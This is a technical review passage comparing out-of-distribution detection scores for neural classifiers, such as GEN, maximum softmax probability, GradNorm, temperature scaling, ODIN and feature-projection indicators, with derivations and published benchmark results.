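Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, proposed an entropy that gives small probabilities much more weight. After sorting the probabilities from largest to smallest, they compute

GEN = Σ_{m=1}^{M} p_m^γ (1 − p_m)^γ

with γ = 0.1 and M equal to a tenth of the classes. A probability of one in a thousand contributes 0.50 to this sum and a probability of one in a million contributes 0.25. In H, the corresponding terms differ by a factor of 500.

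Distant class boundaries affect GEN much more than MP. When the winning probability is close to 1, a losing class has p_j ≈ e^(−(z_k − z_j)), and its term in GEN is about e^(−0.1(z_k − z_j)). A class whose logit is 10 below the winner's then contributes 0.37 to GEN, but only 0.00005 to MP.

Suppose a ten-class network gives 99.9% to one class, and GEN is summed over all ten classes. GEN is 1.0 if one other class has the remaining 0.1%, and 4.1 if the other nine share it equally. An even split between two classes, with nothing on the other eight, has a GEN of 1.7. By GEN, the 99.9% prediction with an evenly shared remainder therefore looks more out-of-distribution than the two-way split, whereas by MP and H the two-way split looks far more out-of-distribution.

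Liu and colleagues also start from the expectation that ID probabilities lie close to a valid target, and reason that even small departures from it should be informative. But very small probabilities also vary at random, and with a thousand classes these variations can swamp the sum. That is why they keep only the top 100. They compared the scores on six ImageNet classifiers, averaging over four sets of OOD images:

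| Classifier | MP | H | GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | 77.0% | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| RepVGG | 78.0% | 79.0% | 81.3% |
| ResNet-50-D | 78.0% | 78.8% | 82.8% |
| ViT | 89.3% | 91.9% | 94.3% |
| DeiT | 79.4% | 80.6% | 84.6% |
| Swin | 87.6% | 89.6% | 91.5% |

The methods rank in the same order on every network, so the probabilities of the classes the network did not predict carry information about unfamiliar inputs. GEN computes no statistics from training data, but Liu and colleagues chose γ and M using results on these same test sets. They then tested the chosen values on two sets of scene photographs they had not used to make the choice, and GEN still led the other methods that need no training data by about one point.

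*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) includes several other entropies, among them the collision entropy, −ln(p_1² + … + p_K²). The collision entropy ranks inputs exactly as GEN does with γ = 1 and all classes included, where GEN is Σ p_k(1 − p_k).

### The 2016 baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the maximum probability on two tasks, detecting OOD inputs and detecting the classifier's own mistakes. Their design was simple. They trained ordinary classifiers for images, text and speech, recorded the winning probability for each test input, and measured how well it separated the two groups. Some of the OOD inputs came from other datasets, some were noise, and some came from topics left out of training. These are some of their results:

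| Training data | OOD inputs | AUROC | Average winning probability on OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Scene photographs | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 97% | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | Scene photographs | 91% | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 88% | 77% |
| Handwritten digits | Other handwritten characters | 96% | 86% |
| Handwritten digits | Printed letters | 85% | 92% |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 95% | 62% |
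| 15 newsgroup topics | 5 other topics | 75% | 65% |
| Newspaper text | Tweets | 80% | 81% |
| Newspaper text | Weblogs | 61% | 93% |

(For newspaper text, the classifier labelled each word with its part of speech.)

Detection was poorest on weblogs, which are close in style to newspapers. Words usually have the same grammatical role in both, so the low AUROC partly means that the classifier coped with the change. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a score based on the distance between the probabilities and an even split, which equals ln K − H, and got results similar to those of the maximum probability.

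In a test with only ID inputs, the indicator detected misclassified inputs with an AUROC of 97% for handwritten digits, 93% for CIFAR-10 and 87% for CIFAR-100. It must therefore give many misclassified ID inputs high values, and these become false alarms when the aim is to find OOD inputs.

### Ambiguity and unfamiliarity

A classifier can be undecided for two reasons. A handwritten digit may look equally like a 1 and a 7, so even a perfect classifier should give each a probability of about 50%. Or the input may be a picture of a shirt, and the network learned nothing about shirts from training on digits. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. MP is about 0.5 for the ambiguous digit, and it will be the same for the shirt if the shirt's features lie on the boundary between 1 and 7.

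The usual objection to softmax scores is that they mix up ambiguous inputs and OOD inputs. How much this matters depends on how common ambiguous inputs are. Suppose 10% of ID inputs are ambiguous and have a lower MP than every OOD input, while the other 90% have a higher MP than every OOD input. The AUROC is then 90%. But a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs has to accept half of the ambiguous ones, and therefore every OOD input, so FPR95 is 100%.

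Pearce and colleagues accept the objection in principle. The 4.2 points of lost AUROC that they attributed to confident predictions away from the training features also included the effect of ambiguous ID inputs, because ambiguity shrinks the region in which an OOD input would stand out. A density model avoids this problem, since an ambiguous digit can still be typical of the training data. The loss is small partly because they chose datasets whose classes overlap little, and they warn that softmax scores may do worse on other datasets. A medical classifier trained on conditions that look alike would be a much harder case.

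Entropy can separate some of these inputs. If the classifier usually divides its probability among two or three related classes for ambiguous inputs but spreads it widely for unfamiliar ones, H will rank the unfamiliar inputs higher, and GEN will do so more strongly. This could be one reason for GEN's results above, though Liu and colleagues did not test it. But an unfamiliar input can also fall between just two classes, and then no function of the probabilities can separate it from an ambiguous ID input, because the probabilities are the same.

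Whether the mixture is a fault also depends on what happens to rejected inputs. If a person reviews them, rejecting the ambiguous digit is sensible because the classifier has a 50% chance of getting it wrong. If the aim is to find broken cameras or new kinds of object, rejecting an ambiguous ID input is a false alarm.

### The gradient itself as an indicator

Since the argument for MP and H starts from small loss gradients on ID inputs, one could try to measure the gradient directly. This requires a label, and the predicted class k is the obvious choice. The gradient on the last layer's weights is then a table of numbers, each the product of an output error p_j − y_j and an entry of u. The absolute values of the errors add up to 2·MP, because the predicted class falls short of its target by MP and the other classes exceed theirs by MP in total. The absolute values of the whole table therefore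 add up to

2 · MP · ‖u‖₁

where ‖u‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of u.

OOD inputs tend to have a higher MP, which makes the gradient larger, but they also tend to have feature vectors with a smaller norm, which makes it smaller. For example, an ID input with MP = 0.01 and ‖u‖₁ = 100 has a gradient size of 2.0, while an OOD input with MP = 0.02 and ‖u‖₁ = 40 has a gradient size of 1.6. The OOD input therefore looks more familiar by gradient size, even though the network is less certain about it.

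Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, avoid this conflict by replacing the predicted class with a uniform label, which gives every class a target of 1/K. The size of the gradient becomes

GradNorm = ‖u‖₁ · Σ_j |p_j − 1/K|

The sum is zero when all classes have equal probability and close to 2 when one class has nearly all of it. A confident prediction therefore makes the gradient for the uniform label larger, as does a long feature vector. Huang and colleagues treat a large value as a sign of an ID input, whereas the optimality condition suggests that ID inputs have a small gradient for the predicted label. These are consistent because training drives the network towards one class per input and never towards an even split, so a familiar input should have a small gradient for its own label and a large one for the uniform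 label.

On a ResNet trained on ImageNet, tested with the same four kinds of OOD images as Liu and Qin used, GradNorm had an average AUROC of 86.3%, compared with 79.3% for the maximum probability. Its FPR95 was 54.7%, compared with 77.0%. When the predicted class was used as the label, the ID and OOD values overlapped heavily, and FPR95 on scene photographs was 48 points higher than with the uniform label. The feature length alone had an AUROC of 74.7% and the output factor alone 81.7%, so multiplying them improved detection. Using the gradients of all the network's parameters instead of only the last layer's weights lowered the AUROC to 81.1%.

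Both factors in the formula are available once the network has made its prediction, and computing the last-layer gradient only multiplies them, which raises the question of what the gradient adds. *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (Igoe, Chung and colleagues, 2022) bases its reply on this point. It examines several gradient scores and finds that simpler combinations of feature length and output probabilities do as well or better.

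One of the scores, ExGrad, averages the gradient size over labels drawn from the network's own probabilities. For the last layer this gives 2‖u‖₁ Σ p_k(1 − p_k), in which the factors conflict as they do with the predicted label. Igoe and colleagues compared it with GradNorm and several scores that use no gradients. The table gives average AUROCs over six pairings of handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10, and over the four ImageNet tests:

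| Score | Small images | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| MP | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| Σ p_k(1 − p_k) | 93.3% | 79.9% |
| Output factor of GradNorm | 93.5% | 81.6% |
| GradNorm | 90.6% | 86.4% |
| ExGrad | 92.5% | 69.4% |
| ‖u‖₁ × energy | 89.6% | 87.9% |

(Energy here is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits, a smooth version of the largest logit.)

On the small images, multiplying by the feature length made both gradient scores worse than their output factors alone. On ImageNet, it improved GradNorm by almost five points, but the product of feature length and energy, which needs no gradient, did better still. ExGrad scored about ten points below its output factor there. Igoe and colleagues call this unclear, but one would expect it when the factors conflict.

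They also tested a common explanation of gradient scores, that an unfamiliar input has a distinctive gradient because the network would have to learn new features to fit it. If so, gradients from the whole network should be more informative than those from the last layer. They designed a score to favour this explanation by computing the gradient on the test input together with one training example of each class, so that the network could not fit the new input by fitting the old classes less well. The average AUROC was 92.5% with the last layer alone and 78.7% with the whole network. The explanation cannot hold for the last layer, because the algebra shows that its gradient contains nothing beyond u and p. Gradients from earlier layers could contain more, but these experiments show no benefit from using them.

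Feature length also adds a risk that MP and H don't have. In the six-network comparison of Liu and colleagues, GradNorm averaged an AUROC of 90.3% on ViT and 73.4% on BiT, but 53.0% on RepVGG, 44.0% on ResNet-50-D, 41.7% on Swin and 32.1% on DeiT. The output factor is unlikely to explain the low scores, because it closely follows the maximum probability, which worked on all six networks. It also changes little among confident predictions. With a thousand classes, an increase in MP from 0.01 to 0.10 typically lowers it by about 9%, and a feature vector 10% longer would cancel that change. GradNorm therefore ranks confident inputs mainly by feature length, and it ranks them in the wrong order on a network where OOD inputs have longer features.

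## Temperature-scaled confidence, the largest logit and ODIN

GEN raises each probability to the power 0.1, which gives unlikely classes more influence on the score. Temperature has a similar effect inside the softmax. It is a positive number T that divides all the logits before the exponentials:

p_k(T) = e^(z_k/T) / (e^(z_1/T) + … + e^(z_K/T))

Training uses T = 1. Raising the ordinary probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to one gives the same p_k(T), so GEN's power of 0.1 corresponds to a temperature of 10. Dividing by T never changes the order of the logits, so the network predicts the same class at every temperature and only its confidence changes. The top class gets all the probability as T approaches zero, and every class approaches 1/K as T grows. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that the entropy rises steadily as T increases.

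Calibration fits T to labelled examples, whereas detection usually fixes it at a large value in advance.

### Fitting the temperature to labelled data

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that calibration can get worse while the classifier makes fewer mistakes. Similarly, in the training run of Soudry and colleagues, the validation loss rose as the error fell. The simplest remedy Guo and colleagues tested, and often the best, was to fit a single temperature T. To do this, one computes the logits of labelled examples not used in training and picks the T that gives the lowest average cross-entropy.

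With β = 1/T, the loss of an example of class y is −βz_y + ln(e^(βz_1) + … + e^(βz_K)). Its derivative with respect to β is −z_y + Σ_j p_j(T) z_j. At the best temperature this averages to zero over the examples, so

average of z_y = average of Σ_j p_j(T) z_j

The left side is the average logit of the true class, and the right side is what that average would be if the probabilities at temperature T were correct. In Mattei and Loureiro's equivalent condition, the average cross-entropy equals its expected value under the model's probabilities, which is their average entropy. In an overconfident network, the true classes have lower logits than the probabilities imply, so fitting raises T above 1.

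The training data cannot take the place of the held-out examples. Taking the dot product of w_k with its own optimality condition and adding up over the classes gives, for the training examples at T = 1,

average of z_y − average of Σ_j p_j z_j = λ(‖w_1‖² + … + ‖w_K‖²)

(This assumes the biases have no weight decay.) The right side is positive, so a network trained to its optimum looks underconfident on its own training data, and a temperature fitted to that data would make it more confident. If the network classifies all the training examples correctly, the best temperature is zero. Calibration therefore needs labelled ID data beyond the training set, so it can't be used in the sample-free setting. It also doesn't guarantee sensible probabilities on unfamiliar inputs. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison in which calibration deteriorated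 as the inputs shifted away from the training distribution.

### Confidence at a temperature of 1000

The indicator T1000 is one minus the largest softmax probability at T = 1000. With k the predicted class, the largest probability again depends only on the gaps between the winning logit and the others:

p_k(T) = 1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠k} e^(−(z_k − z_j)/T))

When the gaps z_k − z_j are small compared with T, each exponential is close to 1 − (z_k − z_j)/T. The gaps add up to K(z_k − z̄), where z̄ is the mean of all K logits, so the denominator is about K − K(z_k − z̄)/T. Since 1/(1 − a) is close to 1 + a for small a,

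p_k(T) ≈ 1/K + (z_k − z̄)/(TK)

The class weight vectors sum to almost zero, so z̄ is almost zero for every input. In the DenseNet that Begon and Geurts trained on CIFAR-10, z̄ is at most about 2 × 10⁻⁵ for a typical test image, while the predicted logit averages 10.2. T1000 therefore ranks inputs by their largest logit.

In their ResNet-50, which has ten classes like the DenseNet, the predicted logit averages 11.3. At that value the formula gives

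T1000 ≈ 1 − 1/10 − 11.3/(1000 × 10) = 0.89887

An input with a largest logit of 5 has a T1000 of 0.8995, and an input with ten equal logits has the maximum of 0.9. All the information is in the third and fourth decimals. Begon and Geurts present T1000 as a way to normalise the logit into a bounded range, but the bounds hardly help with choosing a threshold, because the scale of the logits depends on the strength of weight decay and T1000 varies with that scale, divided by 10,000.

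The narrow range can also cause rounding problems. In 16-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers just below 0.9 are about 0.0005 apart, which corresponds to almost five units of logit. Ranking inputs by the logit itself avoids this.

### The spread of the other logits

Liang and colleagues, who introduced high temperatures for OOD detection as part of ODIN, carried the expansion one term further to explain why they help. They define the average gap and the average squared gap between the winning logit and the others:

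U1 = (1/(K − 1)) Σ_{j≠k} (z_k − z_j)
U2 = (1/(K − 1)) Σ_{j≠k} (z_k − z_j)²

The top probability is then approximately

p_k(T) ≈ 1 / (K − (K − 1)U1/T + (K − 1)U2/(2T²))

A larger U1 raises the top probability and a larger U2 lowers it. U2 equals U1² plus the variance of the gaps, so for a given U1 it measures how spread out the other logits are.

In a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues found that ID images tend to have a larger U1 than OOD images. Among images with the same U1, ID images also tend to have a larger U2. In their example, a picture of a dog had a logit for cat close to the winning one and logits for vehicles far below it, while the losing logits for a picture from Tiny ImageNet were close together. Real classes resemble each other to different degrees, so a picture of a familiar object gives an uneven set of logits. This lowers its top probability and so reduces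 its advantage over OOD images.

A high temperature nearly removes the effect, because U2 is weighted by 1/(2T) relative to U1. If two inputs have the same average gap but the variances of their gaps differ by 20, that difference is worth 0.1 units of U1 at T = 100 and 0.01 at T = 1000. This agrees with the ODIN experiments, in which raising T above about 100 made little further difference. The ODIN paper also proves that, as T goes to infinity, the detection error converges to that of a detector that uses only U1.

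The expansion isn't valid at T = 1, where gaps of 10 or more are much larger than T. A weaker form of the argument still holds there because the exponential is convex. For a given average gap, the sum of exponentials is smallest when all the gaps are equal, so an uneven spread lowers the top probability at every temperature.

### How temperature reverses a ranking

Consider two inputs to a three-class network. Input A has logits 10, 9 and −19, and input B has logits 6, 0 and −6. Both sets average zero. Their largest probabilities are:

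| Temperature | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| 100 | 0.365 | 0.354 |
| 1000 | 0.3367 | 0.3353 |

At T = 1, the softmax confidence is much lower for A than for B, because A's second-largest logit is only one unit below its largest. At high temperatures, the confidence depends mainly on the average gap between the largest logit and the others. This gap is 15 for A and 9 for B, so A has the higher confidence above a temperature of about 13.

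If input A is the picture of the dog, with cat as the second class and lorry as the third, the high temperature correctly ranks it as the more familiar input. But A could also be an unfamiliar animal whose features fall between dog and cat, in which case T = 1 would do better. A high temperature therefore partly remedies the confusion between ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs, but misses some unfamiliar ones near a boundary. It also makes T1000 worse at finding the classifier's mistakes, which often have a close second class. Begon and Geurts found that MP and entropy detect misclassified ID images well and that T1000 detects them less well.

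Such a reversal is impossible with two classes. If class 1 has the larger logit, the top probability is 1/(1 + e^(−(z_1 − z_2)/T)), which increases with the gap z_1 − z_2 at every temperature, so the input with the larger gap always has the higher confidence. With three or more classes, the top probability depends on several gaps, and the temperature sets their relative influence.

### The largest logit and the energy score

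The largest logit can itself serve as an indicator, with its sign reversed so that a high value means OOD. Two indicators in the next section are similar, but ACT leaves out the bias, and PROJ also divides by the length of w_k. Unlike T1000, the largest logit changes when the same constant is added to every logit, so the two agree only if the mean logit is nearly constant across inputs. Someone who has only the network can check this by seeing whether the class weight vectors of its last layer average to nearly zero. If they don't, z_k − z̄ still reproduces the ranking of T1000.

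The energy score, which Igoe and colleagues multiplied by feature length, is a smooth version of the largest logit. Begon credits its use in detection to a 2020 paper by Liu and others, a different group from the one behind GEN. Rearranging the softmax formula shows how it relates to the other indicators:

ln(e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K)) = z_k − ln p_k

The second term, −ln p_k, is zero for a fully confident prediction and at most ln K. It is 0.01 for a probability of 99% and 0.69 for one of 50%. This is small next to logits around 10, so the energy score usually ranks inputs much as the largest logit does. But if two inputs have the same largest logit, the energy score treats the one with the less confident prediction as more familiar, while MP does the opposite. In Begon's plots of a small example with three classes and two features, the contours of T1000, PROJ and the energy score looked nearly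 the same, so he left the energy score out of his experiments.

Raising the temperature in the energy score has a different effect from raising it in the softmax. For large T,

T ln(e^(z_1/T) + … + e^(z_K/T)) ≈ T ln K + z̄ + V/(2T)

where V is the variance of the K logits. With z̄ almost constant, this version ranks inputs by the variance of their logits and no longer by the largest one.

Bayes' rule suggests that the energy score could estimate the ID density, because the exponentials would sum to p_ID(x) if e^(z_k) equalled p(x | k) P(k) for every class. But cross-entropy constrains only the differences between logits, so all the logits for an input could shift by the same amount without changing the loss. In networks with zero-sum weights, that shift is fixed because the logits always average zero. In the earlier example of two normal distributions centred on −1 and +1, the ideal logits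 that average zero are −x and x. The logarithm of the sum is then 0.69 at x = 0, where ID inputs are densest, and 10 at x = 10, where there are practically none. The energy score and the largest logit therefore both wrongly rate x = 10 as more ID than x = 0, as MP did.

### How ODIN changes the input

ODIN combines the high temperature with a small change to the input. It works as follows:

1. Run the network on the input x and note the predicted class k.
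2. Use backpropagation to find the gradient of ln p_k(x; T) with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move every pixel value by the same small amount ε, up if its derivative is positive and down if it is negative.
4. Run the network on the changed input x̃ and compute one minus its largest probability at temperature T.

In symbols, the third step is

x̃ = x + ε sign(∇_x ln p_k(x; T))

If the detector accepts the input, the classifier labels the original image, so the change doesn't affect classification accuracy. The method needs one more forward pass than T1000, plus a backward pass.

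The idea came from adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to lower the probability of the true class and make a network give the wrong answer. Liang and colleagues instead change the input to raise the probability of the class the network already predicts. They expect this probability to rise more for ID inputs than for OOD inputs.

For small ε, each pixel adds ε times the absolute value of its derivative to the log-probability:

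ln p_k(x̃; T) ≈ ln p_k(x; T) + ε ‖∇_x ln p_k(x; T)‖₁

Combining this with the high-temperature expansion, and leaving out the nearly constant z̄, gives

p_k(x̃; T) ≈ 1/K + (z_k + ε ‖∇_x z_k‖₁)/(TK)

ODIN therefore ranks inputs approximately by the largest logit plus a term that increases with that logit's sensitivity to the pixels. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). If the logit's derivatives with respect to these values averaged 1 in absolute value, an ε of 0.0014 would add about 4.3 to the logit.

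The bonus helps only if ID inputs have larger gradients than OOD inputs. Liang and colleagues found that at T = 1000, CIFAR-10 images did have larger gradients than most of their OOD images, even when they compared images with the same softmax score. The claim that ID inputs have small loss gradients applies at T = 1, where the gradient on the feature vector vanishes as the prediction becomes confident. At T = 1000, all the probabilities are close to 1/K, so the gradient of the loss for class k is close to −w_k/T however well the input fits the class. Differences in gradient size between inputs then come from how sensitive the logit is to the pixels. The optimality conditions don't determine that sensitivity, so this part of ODIN is supported only by observation.

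### The original experiments

Liang and colleagues trained DenseNets and Wide ResNets, another type of image network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their OOD images were noise and photographs from Tiny ImageNet and two collections of scenes, LSUN and iSUN, either cropped or shrunk to the size of CIFAR images. They tuned T and ε separately for each OOD set, then repeated some tests with constants tuned on a different one. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, tuning on cropped LSUN scenes gave T = 1000 and ε = 0, which is T1000 without any change to the input. Tuning on cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures gave T = 1000 and ε = 0.0014. Comparing the two separates the effect of the temperature from that of the input change:

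| FPR95 for OOD images | MP | T = 1000, ε = 0 | T = 1000, ε = 0.0014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, shrunk | 40.7% | 14.9% | 7.5% |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3% | 8.1% | 13.8% |
| LSUN, shrunk | 33.6% | 10.4% | 4.8% |
| iSUN | 37.2% | 12.6% | 6.3% |

Most of the improvement came from temperature scaling. The input change roughly halved the remaining errors on three of the sets but made detection worse on cropped LSUN scenes. Very large values of ε harmed detection, probably because the first-order approximation breaks down.

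The gains varied a great deal with the network and the OOD images. The next table compares MP with fully tuned ODIN:

| Network and ID data | OOD images | AUROC, MP | AUROC, ODIN | FPR95, MP | FPR95, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 81.8% | 99.6% | 95.4% | 0.2% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet, shrunk | 70.4% | 90.7% | 82.2% | 44.3% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet, shrunk | 72.2% | 84.0% | 79.2% | 55.9% |
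| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, shrunk | 91.0% | 92.1% | 45.6% | 25.5% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.0% | 89.8% | 57.1% | 47.2% |
| DenseNet, 80 classes of CIFAR-100 | The other 20 classes | 76.6% | 77.8% | 84.1% | 81.1% |

In the last row, the OOD images come from the same collection as the ID images and differ only in their classes. The search gave T = 1 and ε = 0.0002, which means no temperature scaling and almost no input perturbation. Liang and colleagues compared an apple, one of the 80 ID classes, with a red pepper, which was not among them. The network gave them very similar logits, and no temperature can separate two inputs with the same logits.

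### Choosing the perturbation without unfamiliar examples

To avoid tuning on OOD data, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, fix T at 1000, since larger values bring no further gain, and choose ε using only held-out ID images. They try six values from 0.0025 to 0.08 and keep the one that gives the perturbed images the highest average score. If that value seems too large, they suggest halving it. This procedure needs no labels, but it isn't sample-free because it needs ID images.

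The criterion also ignores OOD images, so the ε that raises the scores of ID images the most may raise those of OOD images by just as much. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, ODIN tuned this way raised the AUROC on shrunk Tiny ImageNet images from 76.4% for MP to 91.1%. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, it lowered the AUROC from 91.5% to 90.1%. Hsu and colleagues quote 98.5% for ODIN tuned on OOD images with the same type of network. One possible reason for the drop is that even the smallest ε on Hsu and colleagues' list exceeds the 0.0014 that Liang and colleagues usually found best for CIFAR-10, assuming both groups scaled the pixels the same way.

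They also tested what kind of unfamiliarity ODIN detects. They trained a network on photographs of 173 kinds of object and tested it on nine sets of OOD images, including these three:

| OOD images | AUROC, MP | AUROC, ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of 172 other kinds of object | 75.1% | 69.9% |
| Sketches of the same kinds of object | 75.5% | 80.7% |
| Quick line drawings of the same kinds of object | 78.8% | 96.4% |

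ODIN was better than MP at detecting a change of style but worse at detecting new classes in the same style. This is the opposite of what an operator needs to reject the lorry and still classify the night photographs.

The other half of Generalized ODIN changes the classifier so that each logit is a quotient h_k(x)/g(x). An extra branch of the network computes g(x), a number between 0 and 1, from the feature vector. It acts as a learned temperature that varies with the input. Hsu and colleagues derive this form from conditional probability. The probability of a class given that the input is ID equals the joint probability of the class and "ID" divided by the probability of "ID". An unfamiliar input might have a joint probability of 0.09 and an ID probability of 0.1, and the ordinary softmax would output only their ratio, 90%.

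The method uses the largest h_k as the score, in the hope that training makes h and g behave like the numerator and the denominator. The loss doesn't guarantee this, because many pairs of h and g have the same quotient. With cosines between features and class vectors as the h_k, the AUROC on shrunk Tiny ImageNet pictures reached 98.6% for CIFAR-100, while the accuracy fell from 77.0% to 75.9%. On the photographs of new kinds of object, the AUROC was 69.8%, no better than ODIN's. The method requires training a new classifier, so it can't be applied to one that is already trained.

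In the sample-free setting, the temperature T and the constant ε must both be fixed beforehand. Fixing T is reasonable because the ranking converges as T grows, and the limiting score, the largest logit minus the mean, has no constant to choose. ε has no such limit. Begon and Geurts use 0.0008, which they describe as the original paper's default, but Liang and colleagues tuned ε separately in each case and got values between 0 and 0.0038. The value 0.0008 occurs for two Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. For the DenseNet, the best value was usually 0.0014 on CIFAR-10 and between 0.0018 and 0.0038 on CIFAR-100.

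The effect of a given ε also depends on how the pixels are scaled. If the network receives pixel values divided by a standard deviation of 0.25, a step of 0.0008 in its input is a step of 0.0002 in the original image. ODIN with fixed constants is thus sample-free in that the operator needs no data to run it, but the operator cannot tell whether the constants suit the network. The software library detectors sets T = 1000 and ε = 0 by default in its version of ODIN, which turns it into T1000.

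### A reversed sign

Begon and Geurts also print a different formula for the input change:

x′ = x + ε sign(∇_x E(x, p(x)))

Here E is the cross-entropy loss, and its second argument is the target. The loss for the predicted class is −ln p_k, so adding the sign of its gradient lowers the confidence, whereas Liang and colleagues raise it. Begon and Geurts call the change adversarial noise, which is consistent with the formula.

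The printed target is also a problem because it is the network's own output p(x). Holding the target fixed while differentiating makes the gradient at the logits p − p = 0, so the input doesn't change. If the target varies with x, the loss is the entropy H, and the formula moves the input towards higher entropy. Begon's thesis fixes this by using the predicted class as the target, but keeps the plus sign. Its formula also takes the gradient at T = 1, where the closest competing classes determine the direction of the change, while the original takes it at the same high temperature as the final score. Begon remarks that it is unclear how much the direction affects ODIN's results in general.

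A reversed sign can change whether an ID input scores above an OOD input. If the gradients at the two temperatures point in roughly the same direction, the approximate score changes from z_k + ε‖∇_x z_k‖₁ to z_k − ε‖∇_x z_k‖₁. Suppose an ID and an OOD input both have a largest logit of 8, and the gradient term is 2 for the ID input and 1 for the OOD input. The original method correctly scores the ID input higher, at 10 against 9, but reversing the sign lowers the scores to 6 and 7 and puts the OOD input first.

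The formulas don't establish which direction the experiments used, since the code may differ from them. The version of ODIN in detectors subtracts the sign of the loss gradient, in agreement with Liang and colleagues. Determining the direction Begon and Geurts used in their experiments would require checking the code that Begon links on a poster about the work.

The results don't settle it either. With the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, their ODIN had an AUROC of 75.9% on Tiny ImageNet, against 83.5% for T1000, so the input change made detection worse, as the wrong sign would be expected to do. But Hsu and colleagues used the original sign and also found ODIN worse than MP on photographs with a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, Begon and Geurts's ODIN ranked well above T1000 for all three of their networks, which a reversed sign could produce only if the OOD images had the larger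 gradients.

Their ODIN figures are therefore weak evidence for or against the method of Liang and colleagues. Their T1000 figures don't have this problem, because T1000 doesn't change the input.

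## Feature norm, angle and projection on the predicted class

The largest logit combines several properties of the feature vector and the last layer. If α is the angle between u and w_k, then

z_k = ‖w_k‖ ‖u‖ cos α + b_k

Begon and Geurts start from the same premise as for MP. An ID input should have a small loss gradient, so its predicted class k should have a large logit. When the logits average zero, as they nearly do after training with weight decay, a top probability of p requires

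z_k ≥ ((K − 1)/K) ln((K − 1) p/(1 − p))

This bound holds because, for a given z_k, the top probability is highest when all the other logits are equal. With ten classes, a top probability of 99.9% requires z_k to be at least 8.2.

Begon and Geurts derive two conditions from this: u should be long, and cos α should be close to 1. Only the first is strictly necessary. A short vector can't reach a logit of 8.2 in any direction, but a badly aligned one can if it is long enough. The two conditions lead to four indicators:

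NORM = −‖u‖
ANG = 1 − cos α
PROJ = −‖u‖ cos α
ACT = −w_k·u = −‖w_k‖ ‖u‖ cos α

| Indicator | What it ignores |
|---|---|
| NORM | The direction of u, and therefore the predicted class |
| ANG | The length of u, the length of w_k and the bias |
| PROJ | The length of w_k and the bias |
| ACT | The bias |

None of the four indicators accounts for how close the second-best class is. They also respond differently to the component of u perpendicular to w_k. Suppose u has a projection of 4 on w_k and a perpendicular component of 3, so its length is 5 and its cosine with w_k is 0.8. Doubling the perpendicular component to 6 leaves PROJ and ACT unchanged. It raises the length to 7.2, so the input looks more familiar under NORM, and lowers the cosine to 0.55, so the input looks less familiar under ANG.

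Begon and Geurts give the spread of these values for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows medians, with the range of the middle half of the images in brackets:

| Indicator | CIFAR-10 test images | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| NORM | −6.34 (−6.97 to −5.78) | −6.02 (−6.63 to −5.46) |
| ANG | 0.31 (0.27 to 0.39) | 0.58 (0.48 to 0.66) |
| PROJ | −4.28 (−4.87 to −3.61) | −2.55 (−3.28 to −1.96) |

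The typical OOD feature is only 5% shorter than the typical ID feature, but its cosine with the predicted class is 0.42, compared with 0.69 for the ID feature. The interquartile ranges of ID and OOD images overlap heavily for NORM and not at all for ANG and PROJ. In this network, OOD images therefore have lower logits mostly because of the direction of their features.

### When projection and logit rank inputs differently

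PROJ, ACT and the logit always rank two inputs with the same predicted class in the same order, because ‖w_k‖ and b_k are the same for both. Their rankings can disagree on inputs with different predicted classes, unless all class weight vectors have the same length and all biases are equal.

Begon and Geurts expect lengths and biases to be nearly constant unless something makes the classes unequal, such as some having far more training examples than others. Suppose a common class has a weight vector of length 2 and a bias of 1, and a rare class has a weight vector of length 1.5 and a bias of −1. Here are three inputs:

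| Input | Predicted class | Projection | w_k·u | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common | 4.0 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | Rare | 5.6 | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| 3 | Rare | 5.0 | 7.5 | 6.5 |

From most to least familiar, PROJ ranks the inputs 2, 3, 1; ACT ranks them 2, 1, 3; and the logit ranks them 1, 2, 3. The logit favours the common class, partly through that class's bias. This is reasonable for predicting a label but is weak evidence of whether an input is unusual. PROJ removes that advantage along with any real information in the weight lengths, and an operator without data can't check which effect is larger.

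### Counting only the positive weights

In the CIFAR networks of Begon and Geurts, no feature is negative but most of the class weights are. A feature with a negative weight for a class can only lower that class's logit. A class may therefore win because other features rule out its rivals, without the input looking much like the class itself. To catch such inputs, Begon and Geurts restrict three of the indicators to the set P of positions where w_k is not negative:

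NORM+ = −√(Σ_{i∈P} u_i²)
ACT+ = −Σ_{i∈P} w_ki u_i
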